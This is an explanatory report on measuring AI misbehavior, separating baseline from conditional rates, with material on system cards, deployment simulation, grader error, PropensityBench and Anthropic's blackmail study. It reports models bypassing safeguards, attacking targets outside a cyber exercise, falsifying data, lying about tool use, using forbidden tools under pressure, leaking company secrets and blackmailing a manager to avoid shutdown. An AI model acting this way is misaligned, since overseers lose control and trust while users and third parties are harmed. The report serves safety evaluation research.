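# Conditional and baseline propensity: two rates of AI misbehavior and the safety claims that rest on them

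## Two rates for the same misbehavior

An AI model's propensity is how likely it is to behave in a given way, not whether it can. Researchers can measure a model's propensity to misbehave over ordinary use or under a condition that might provoke the misbehavior, and the results for the same model can differ widely. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with the model, an automated monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehavior, a rate of 0.063 percent. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put the model into simulated cybersecurity challenges, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent.

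Both figures can be right. The coding figure approximates a baseline rate, the share of ordinary use in which a model misbehaves. The cyber figure is a conditional rate, the share of cases meeting a specified condition in which a model misbehaves. AISI's condition combined a very hard task, earlier failed attempts, and an internet connection that someone seemed to have left on by accident.

OpenAI and AISI defined and measured misbehavior differently, so dividing one rate by the other doesn't show that the condition makes Astra about 190 times worse. Misbehavior broadly means an action that the developer or user did not sanction and would object to. OpenAI counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, while AISI counted attacks beyond the scope of the challenge. OpenAI also sampled one final turn per task,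 whereas AISI tested runs of up to 200 turns with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, as its paper *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains. Some of the gap surely comes from the condition, but these two numbers alone aren't enough to determine how much.

### Why the answer is a probability

Unlike most software, a language model usually doesn't return the same output every time it gets the same input. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program running it draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A long coding task involves thousands of these draws, and an early one can change how the rest of the run goes. The same request may therefore end with the model asking for permission in one run and taking a password without permission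 in another.

No one can tell from the code how often a model will misbehave. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that developers shape a model through training and do not program its individual behaviors. They therefore have to run the model and count how often it misbehaves.

That is why testers run the same scenario more than once. AISI ran each of its starting scenarios five times. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels 17 times. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also tried a version of the prompt that explained what harm the bad data would do, and Astra falsified nothing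 in 20,000 runs. So the probability of misbehavior depends on both the model and the situation, and a small change to the situation can change it.

### Capability and propensity

A capability test measures what a model can do when instructed to do it. AISI ran one on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, telling models to take administrative control of the research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because the models were told to attack, the result doesn't show whether either would attack a network uninvited.

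A propensity test lets the model choose whether to misbehave. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second AI model that reviews risky commands has just refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

In 2023, Apollo Research defined a system's propensity as its tendency "to express one behavior over another", and illustrated it with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. GPT-3.5 usually declined to write harmful content, but it did write such content when users found prompts that got past its training. Its refusals therefore had to reflect propensity, not a lack of ability.

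In practice the two are harder to separate than this suggests. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, an essay from a project at the research program AI Safety Camp, distinguishes propensities that depend heavily on capability from those that hardly do. Truthfulness is heavily dependent, because a model must know the facts to state them. Honesty, meaning that a model's statements match its beliefs, is much less so. A new model that has learned more facts will score higher on a truthfulness test even if it is no more honest than the last one.

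Tests of attacks have the same problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI found Astra completed more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that plant malicious code in software other people rely on) than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the still older GPT-5.5 completed none. The completion rate is the probability that a model attempts an attack multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds, so it can rise from one generation to the next through skill alone. Counting attempts as well as completions gets closer to measuring propensity, though a model may also not attempt an attack because it doesn't know how to begin.

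Neither count establishes a model's motives. The essay uses "propensity" only for what a model does, and the rates in the following chapters likewise describe only behavior.

The vocabulary is fairly new. Researchers have used the term "alignment evaluation" since at least December 2021. In July 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defined it as a test of the circumstances under which a model would actually try to do something, so his definition already included a condition. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* traces the use of "propensity evaluation" in AI safety to an October 2023 online post about responsible scaling policies, the commitments by which AI companies tie safeguards to what their models can do. Apollo's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* used the term a month later. "Disposition evaluation" and "preference evaluation" are also used for much the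 same thing.

### Where the figures come from and what they are for

Developers publish many of these rates in system cards, documents that give a model's test results and the developer's safety assessment at release. Astra's system card covers topics from training data to resistance against manipulative prompts, and includes findings from outside testers, including AISI and Apollo. OpenAI revised or extended the card on three dates in the month of its release, and has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for Astra's successor.

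Many of the figures in a system card come from stress tests, which use scenarios designed or selected to bring out misbehavior. In a designed test, according to CSIS, researchers give a model a goal and some tools or sensitive information, then add pressure, such as conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown, or a chance to evade oversight. AISI's cyber simulation is one example. A selected test uses real material, but the sample is unrepresentative. OpenAI, for instance, checks Astra's factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and warns that the resulting error rates should be much higher than those in normal use. Such tests are good for finding faults and comparing models, but they don't directly estimate how often users will encounter those faults.

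Readers of a system card usually want to know whether the model is safe enough to use. The formal answer is a safety case, which AISI describes as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. The simplest kind rests on inability, since a model's propensity to attempt a serious cyberattack hardly matters if it cannot carry one out. AISI published a template for that argument in November 2024. OpenAI can no longer use the argument for Astra, because it places Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, where a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. An argument that Astra is safe has to rest on what the model tends to do and on the safeguards around it. This is the main reason propensity figures, long a minor part of model testing, now matter so much.

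### Notation

Let x be a context, meaning everything available to the model when it acts, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and the files and tools it can reach. Let p(x) be the probability that the model misbehaves in that context. Apollo's 10,000 runs of one simulated task give an estimate of about 0.0017 for p(x). Most published figures are averages of p(x) over many contexts, so they depend heavily on which contexts are included.

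The four quantities below depend on a condition of interest, such as a threat, a temptation or an attack, and on all the contexts a deployed model encounters, weighted by how often each comes up.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b | baseline rate | average of p(x) over deployed contexts without the condition |
| c | conditional rate | average of p(x) over contexts with the condition |
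| q | exposure | share of deployed contexts in which the condition occurs |
| r | overall rate | average of p(x) over all deployed contexts, which works out as r = (1 − q)b + qc |

A driver's record has the same structure. Her accident rate is r over all trips, b on trips without black ice, and c on trips with it, and q is the share of trips with black ice. If she moves from Florida to Norway, her overall accident rate will probably rise even if her skill on either surface stays the same, because q is higher. Similarly, b and c describe how a model behaves, and q describes the situations its users put it in.

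One reason to report conditional rates is that a single average can hide large differences between contexts. Suppose a model misbehaves at an average rate of 0.1 percent across a thousand equally common contexts. The probability of misbehavior, p(x), could be 0.001 in every context, or it could be 1 in one context and zero in the other 999. In the second case, anyone who finds the bad context can produce the misbehavior at will. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* suggests weighting each scenario by its likelihood and reporting how widely the results vary. Where they vary a lot, it suggests defining conditional propensities so that behavior within each condition is more uniform.

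Ordinary use includes some pressure, so a figure from everyday traffic is, strictly speaking, closer to r than to b. In one of the serious cases from OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, a safeguard blocked a deployment and Astra rewrote the script to allow an exception. In another, Astra tried to make a change directly in the database after an application denied it access. If the condition is "a control blocks what the user asked for", those tasks count toward c. The difference between b and r is small when the condition is rare or barely changes the model's behavior, but it can be large otherwise.

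The other complication is that a stress test estimates c by averaging p(x) over scenarios that a tester wrote, which may not resemble the situations in which the condition arises in real use. The wording of the condition also matters. When AISI edited its challenges to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra's out-of-scope attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. "A hard cyber task with the internet left on" and "a hard cyber task with the internet off limits" are different conditions, and each has its own c.

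No developer can measure p(x) everywhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model can't be put in every environment it might encounter, and describes three partial substitutes: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make the model misbehave. OpenAI treats these as suited to different questions, so a figure from one can't simply replace a figure from another. Anyone basing a safety claim on such figures has to know which rate the claim needs and how developers measure and report it. Because a deployed model encounters both ordinary and adverse conditions, they also have to know how the two rates combine.

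## The baseline rate: misbehavior in ordinary use

The baseline rate, b, excludes contexts where the condition of interest is present. To measure it, a tester has to decide which product, users and weeks count as deployment, and whether to count messages, tasks or conversations. Two testers who decide differently can publish different rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

### What counts as ordinary use

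The rate depends heavily on what people use the model for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for this, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

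Suppose a chatbot has only those two kinds of conversation, with rates of 8 percent for relationship talk and 1 percent for the other. If relationship talk grows from a tenth of the traffic to a third, the overall rate rises from 1.7 to 3.3 percent even though the model hasn't changed. Real traffic does shift this much. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that over 70 percent of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work in mid-2025, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

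Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of Claude conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the increase came from changes in the models or in the people giving feedback.

### Messages, tasks and conversations

The choice of unit can change the baseline rate by a factor of 20 or more. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.05 percent of its messages, or 1 in 2,000, and every conversation contains 20 of its messages. If each message carries the same independent risk, the chance that a conversation includes at least one bad message is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^20, or about 1 percent. For a task that takes five such conversations, the chance is about 4.9 percent.

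But bad messages may cluster in the same conversations. If every conversation that goes wrong does so in all 20 of its messages, the rate per conversation is 0.05 percent, the same as the rate per message. A rate of 0.05 percent per message is therefore compatible with anything from 0.05 to 1 percent per conversation, and converting between the two requires knowing how the bad messages are distributed across conversations.

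Published figures suggest that rare events cluster heavily among a few users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 percent of messages, and 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe users, not misbehavior by the model, but the arithmetic is the same. Totals from United Nations University work out to about 25 messages per user per week. At that rate, if the signs were scattered at random over messages, about 0.25 percent of users would show them in a week, more than three times OpenAI's estimate.

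### What a random sample estimates

A random sample of deployed use estimates the overall rate, r, but in practice it often estimates b. Suppose the condition is a threat to shut the model down, and one message in 10 million contains such a threat. A sample of a million messages then has about a 90 percent chance of containing no threats. If it contains none, the measured rate estimates b and doesn't show how the model responds to threats.

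If the condition occurs in 1 percent of messages instead, the same sample will include about 10,000 examples of it, and the result will be an estimate of r. A tester who wants b has to find and remove those examples.

### Monitoring live traffic

The most direct way to measure the baseline rate is to take a random sample of a released model's real conversations, have a grader label each one, and divide the number that contain misbehavior by the number sampled. The grader is usually another language model with written instructions, because people can't read a million conversations and often shouldn't read them for privacy reasons.

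Sharma and colleagues first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was reality distortion, which includes confirming a user's delusions and supplying made-up information. Severe cases occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

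Both stages introduce some error. The small model kept almost 90 percent of the conversations it should have kept, so roughly a tenth never reached the main grader. The main grader came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but a one-level error can move a conversation into or out of "severe".

When misbehavior is rare, a plain random sample also wastes most of the labeling effort on harmless material. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles the same problem with posts that break its rules. An existing classifier gives each post a risk score, and the system samples risky posts more often. It then corrects for this by counting a post with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth as much.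 Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year.

Monitoring can also show whether a fix worked. OpenAI estimated from recent traffic that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65 percent. That is a drop in a conditional rate, because the denominator includes only those conversations.

Monitoring can measure the baseline rate only once people are using the model, which is too late to help a developer decide whether to release it.

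### Deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for getting the figure earlier, which it calls deployment simulation. It replays conversations that people had with the current model, but has the next model write the responses. The replayed coding tasks behind GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.063 percent are an example. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure in five steps:

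1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehavior that no one has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grader's instructions for each, and count. The share of responses that the grader marks is the forecast.
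5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

The graders in step 4 stay the same because changing their instructions after release could itself create a gap between forecast and outcome. Step 1 draws messages rather than conversations, so long conversations contribute more to the result than short ones. Each replay stops after one response, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In the team's early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

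The team tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The team tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others involved the model misleading the user, for example by claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't.

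The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts in March 2026, before release, but then improved its software and registered new ones on April 20. No one on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The final forecasts were therefore blind, though the team didn't produce them entirely before release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

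Across 60 forecasts, 20 each for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and realized rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If a behavior's real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

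The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The real rates ranged from around 1 to over 300 per 100,000 responses, so a method that got only the order of magnitude right would still produce a high correlation. Forecasts that were always three times too high would have a perfect correlation of 1.

A harder test is whether simulation beats simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, it didn't. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The individual results, in cases per 100,000 responses, show why:

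| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. The two results almost cancel out in the scoring.

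An earlier version of the analysis made simulation look better, partly because a transcription error put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The team found the error after seeing the outcomes and reported the corrected result, even though it is worse for the method.

Simulation is more likely to beat the old rate as a forecast when a behavior's rate has changed a lot. Eleven behaviors became at least 1.5 times more or less common in GPT-5.4, and simulation was closer than the old rate on eight of them, compared with three of the other nine. Simulation also did somewhat better than forecasts derived from deliberately difficult prompts. Developers most need to know about large changes, but no one knows before release which behaviors will change, so a developer can't choose to trust the simulation only in those cases.

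### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have revealed it before release. The forecast for GPT-5.4, however, was 21 times too low. It implied that the behavior would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled.

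A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new model send different prompts. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the prompts fixed, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate had to come mainly from the environment. To isolate the effect of the prompts, they compared GPT-5.4's responses to prompts from its own users with its responses to prompts from GPT-5.2's users.

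The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was generating the simulated responses with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since fixed. The 21-fold error therefore looks more like an engineering fault than a flaw in the idea, although only forecasts for later models can confirm this.

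Prompts also mattered, though less. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between models. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks. The team now thinks it might have been better to sample only the most recent conversations.

### Coding agents

The baseline rate is easier to measure in chat than in agentic coding. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task as it reads files, runs commands and contacts servers, and the results depend on systems that have changed since the task was first run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

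OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the result of each tool call. The simulator has a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. It can also actually run some commands in an isolated copy of the code.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. They showed a grader, also built on GPT-5.4, pairs of one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. The grader chose the simulated run in 11.6 percent of pairs without the extra material and in 49.5 percent with all of it, about what guessing would produce.

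When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its misbehavior rates were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This is a good result for the simulated environment, but it doesn't test how well the method forecasts a different model with different prompts. The sample also included only tasks for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code, so it may not represent all coding work by OpenAI employees.

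### A version for outside evaluators

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public ones could be used instead. The public conversations came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose participants got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to release their chats. Five OpenAI models wrote new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the misbehavior rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

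Estimates from the old conversations were surprisingly useful. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking in these conversations was similar to its rate in real use, although the conversations predate the model by more than a year. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

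WildChat is least reliable for the kinds of use that have changed most. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents than for the rest. That isn't surprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's written reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misleading and similar behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for cases where a model conceals its uncertainty roughly tripled. It is unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models, because its conversations come from ChatGPT and only OpenAI's real traffic was available for checking.

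### When a sample contains no failures

A sample with no failures limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, though the rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

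If a behavior never appears in WildChat's 100,000 conversations, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 percent. For a service that sends 100 million messages a day, that still allows up to 3,000 cases a day.

The rule of three assumes that an audit would detect a behavior that appeared even once. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's traffic for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They assumed, more cautiously, that their audit was certain to detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They could therefore rule out only behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three would have put that limit at about 1 in 230,000.

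The trials also have to be independent. If failures cluster within conversations, 100,000 messages from 5,000 conversations provide much less evidence than 100,000 messages from separate ones. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure, which no real grader does.

### Grader error

Graders can miss bad responses or wrongly flag good ones. When misbehavior is rare, wrongly flagging good responses can distort the measured rate much more. If 1,000 of a million responses are bad, a grader that catches all of them but also flags 0.1 percent of the good responses will flag 1,000 bad responses and 999 good ones. The measured rate will then be almost twice the true rate of 0.1 percent.

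Dobi and colleagues, who discuss this case, use a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

f is the share of good responses that the grader wrongly flags, and s is the share of bad responses that it correctly flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar correction with a confidence interval, and shows that uncorrected grading tends to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones.

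The correction requires an accurate estimate of f, which is hard to get when f is small. Suppose people check 1,000 good responses and find that the grader flagged none. By the rule of three, f could still be as high as 0.3 percent, three times the true rate in the example. To correct a rate of a few cases per 100,000, testers would need to check a very large number of responses by hand.

Missed failures are a bigger problem when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model grader that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. In one test the grader reported a failure rate of zero, and the correction formula can't recover the true rate from that. Without human checks, a reported zero doesn't set an upper bound on the true rate either. If human checks show that a grader catches a fifth of all failures,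 the rule of three still applies, but the upper bound rises from 3/n to 15/n.

Grader error also affects what the correlation of 0.91 means. Williams and colleagues used the same graders for the simulated and real responses. A grader that consistently counted twice as many failures as there were would double both figures, and the forecasts would look just as accurate. The study therefore shows how well simulation predicts the graded failure rate, which may differ from the true rate.

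For misleading behavior, the graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. They count a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the information isn't true. If a future model's written reasoning is less legible or skips steps, its measured rate could fall even if it misleads users as often as before.

### What old traffic leaves out

The ChatGPT figures cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. They come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees' chats, business accounts, coding agents, and programs that connect to the models directly. People may well use temporary chats for things they would rather not keep, and a company's automated program may send very different requests from those a person types into ChatGPT. A baseline rate measured on the included conversations may therefore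 not apply to the excluded uses.

Sample size also limits which failures testers can find. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million, so testers need other methods to find it.

A bigger sample of old conversations wouldn't help with new uses. People gave GPT-5.2 the kinds of work they thought it could do, using the tools it had. When a new model can do more, they will give it longer tasks and connect it to more of their accounts and files, and some of the situations that result won't resemble any in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and aren't evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in a model's abilities or access.

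## The conditional rate: misbehavior once a condition is present

When past conversations don't cover a situation, a tester usually has to construct it to find out how a model behaves. How often the model misbehaves in the test is an estimate of the conditional rate, c.

The conditional rate is defined only once the condition is specified. "Under pressure" is too vague for estimating how often a model misbehaves, just as "bad weather" is too vague for estimating how likely a driver is to crash, since it could mean drizzle or black ice. The description often has to be quite detailed, as the effect of a firmer internet ban in AISI's cyber challenges showed.

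### Attacks, pressure and opportunity

In an attack, someone tries to make the model misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the model will read. Attackers choose inputs they expect to work, so the average attack matters less than the best one they can find. They can also try again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent. A rate for attacks therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker's skill and number of attempts.

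Situational pressure gives the model a reason to misbehave even though no one wants it to. The model may face a tight deadline, a threat of replacement, or a conflict between its instructions and what the company now wants. These circumstances don't adapt to the model's weaknesses as an attacker does, so the average misbehavior rate across many of them is useful, provided the tester has a fair sample.

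Sometimes the condition is only an opportunity, such as a password in a file the model can read or a forbidden tool that still works. These opportunities are hard to avoid once a model has access to files and tools, so even a low conditional rate can matter.

Many tests combine these conditions. AISI's cyber challenges included both an opportunity (the internet connection) and pressure (a very hard task and earlier failures). A tester has to vary the conditions separately to find out which of them matters.

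### PropensityBench

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to raise pressure in measured steps in *PropensityBench*, a test with 979 simulated workplace scenarios. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources. In each scenario, the model has a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Misbehavior means calling the harmful tool, which is simulated and does no real damage.

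The safe tool always fails with an error message attributing the fault to another system, so there is no point in debugging. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool.

At first the model gets only the task. If it hasn't used the harmful tool after 12 turns, or if it gives up sooner, it receives a message that adds pressure. There are 12 of these messages, each stronger than the last, with up to 12 more turns after each. Every run uses one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the model, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The messages also progress from automated notices to messages from top executives or board members.

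The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which selected models used the harmful tool. The averages cover all 12 models in the study.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
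| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

For the last column, the team gave the harmful tool a blander name. For instance, "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". The tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same, yet o3's rate almost quadrupled. When asked directly, models answered in more than 99 percent of scenarios that the harmful tool was off limits, so they weren't confused about the rules. Dangerous functions in real software seldom have names that make the danger obvious, so the last column may be a better guide to behavior under pressure than the one before it.

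The models also failed at different levels of pressure. In the scenarios where GPT-4o failed, it did so at an average pressure level of 5.8 out of 12, compared with 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results date from November 2025 and describe old models. Scale AI's *PropensityBench* (2025), the public leaderboard for the test, lists the same 12 models. Their developers have since released newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic (2026) was testing by summer 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which is newer still. The figures still help show how such a test works, but they aren't estimates for current models.

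### Why a control arm doesn't give a baseline rate

In their summary of the results, *Crumbling Under Pressure*, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) call the 18.6 percent average a "baseline risk". It is a control-arm rate, measured after testers remove the pressure from a scenario but keep its setting and temptation, so it is not the baseline rate b, which is the rate in ordinary use without the condition.

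Even without pressure, the model in every run has a harmful tool that works and a safe tool that doesn't, so it can finish the task only by using the harmful one. Most ordinary work involves no such harmful tool, and the safe method usually succeeds. The 18.6 percent is therefore another conditional rate, where the condition is that a harmful method is available and the safe one has failed. Reading it as a baseline would imply that a typical model does something dangerous in nearly one in five ordinary tasks.

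A control arm should show how much misbehavior the pressure adds, but in PropensityBench the two arms also differ in length. The no-pressure figure covers one stage of up to 12 turns, while the full-pressure figure covers 13 such stages, so the model has many more chances to fail in the full-pressure arm.

For o3, repeated chances to misbehave could alone account for the increase. If pressure had no effect and the average risk stayed at 2.2 percent per stage, up to 25 percent of runs could end in misbehavior by the last stage, and the observed figure was 10.5 percent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation with 3.7 percent per stage gives at most 39 percent, half of the 77.8 percent that Sehwag and colleagues observed. Either the pressure or the accumulated failed attempts must have made that model more likely to misbehave later in the run.

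Sehwag and colleagues find that many harmful calls come immediately after a pressure message, including over 90 percent of GPT-4o's. But each message also prompts the model to resume a task it had abandoned or run out of turns to finish. A control arm with 12 neutral reminders would show how much of the effect comes from asking the model again.

### Anthropic's blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment" by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. According to The Decoder, a model worked as an autonomous email agent with access to a company's sensitive data. In one scenario it learned that a manager was about to shut it down, and that the manager was having an affair. The model misbehaved if it threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager canceled the shutdown.

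The study covered 16 models. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart from the study that shows a rate of 95 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The condition behind these rates was that the model was about to be shut down, had damaging information about the person responsible, and could send email without anyone checking. Fortune (2025) describes the test as leaving Opus 4 only two real options, to accept replacement or attempt blackmail. A model that could have appealed to another manager might have behaved quite differently.

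Anthropic also tested a version of the scenario in which the replacement model had the same goals as the current one, so replacement was less of a threat to those goals. Blackmail became less common but didn't disappear, according to the press report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. The conflict over goals therefore explained some of the behavior. The rest could have come from the threat of replacement or from other parts of the scenario that steered the model toward blackmail.

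According to the same press report, Anthropic thinks blackmail isn't typical or likely for most leading models as people use them today. This is compatible with the 96 percent rate, which applies only when all the parts of the condition are present.

Later models misbehave much less often in some versions of the test. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, adapted several of Anthropic's scenarios, including one that tests whether a model leaks the company's intellectual property. Claude Opus 4 leaked it in 44 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 37 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never did in a combined 1,736 runs.

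The improvement depends on the scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked the intellectual property in 1,448 runs, but it misbehaved in 89 percent of runs in another scenario adapted from the same study. The zero leak rate is also hard to interpret, because in most runs of the leak scenario the model at least considered that it might be in a test.

Anthropic studied this again in summer 2026 with newer models. It presents the results as what it finds when it actively looks for serious misbehavior, and searching in this way affects what a rate means.

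### How testers choose their scenarios

When Järviniemi and colleagues built scenarios to test for misbehavior, the early versions typically produced none. They revised the scenarios until some appeared, which sometimes took around a dozen changes. They believe this practice is common in the field, and point out that Anthropic's study openly lists similar revisions.

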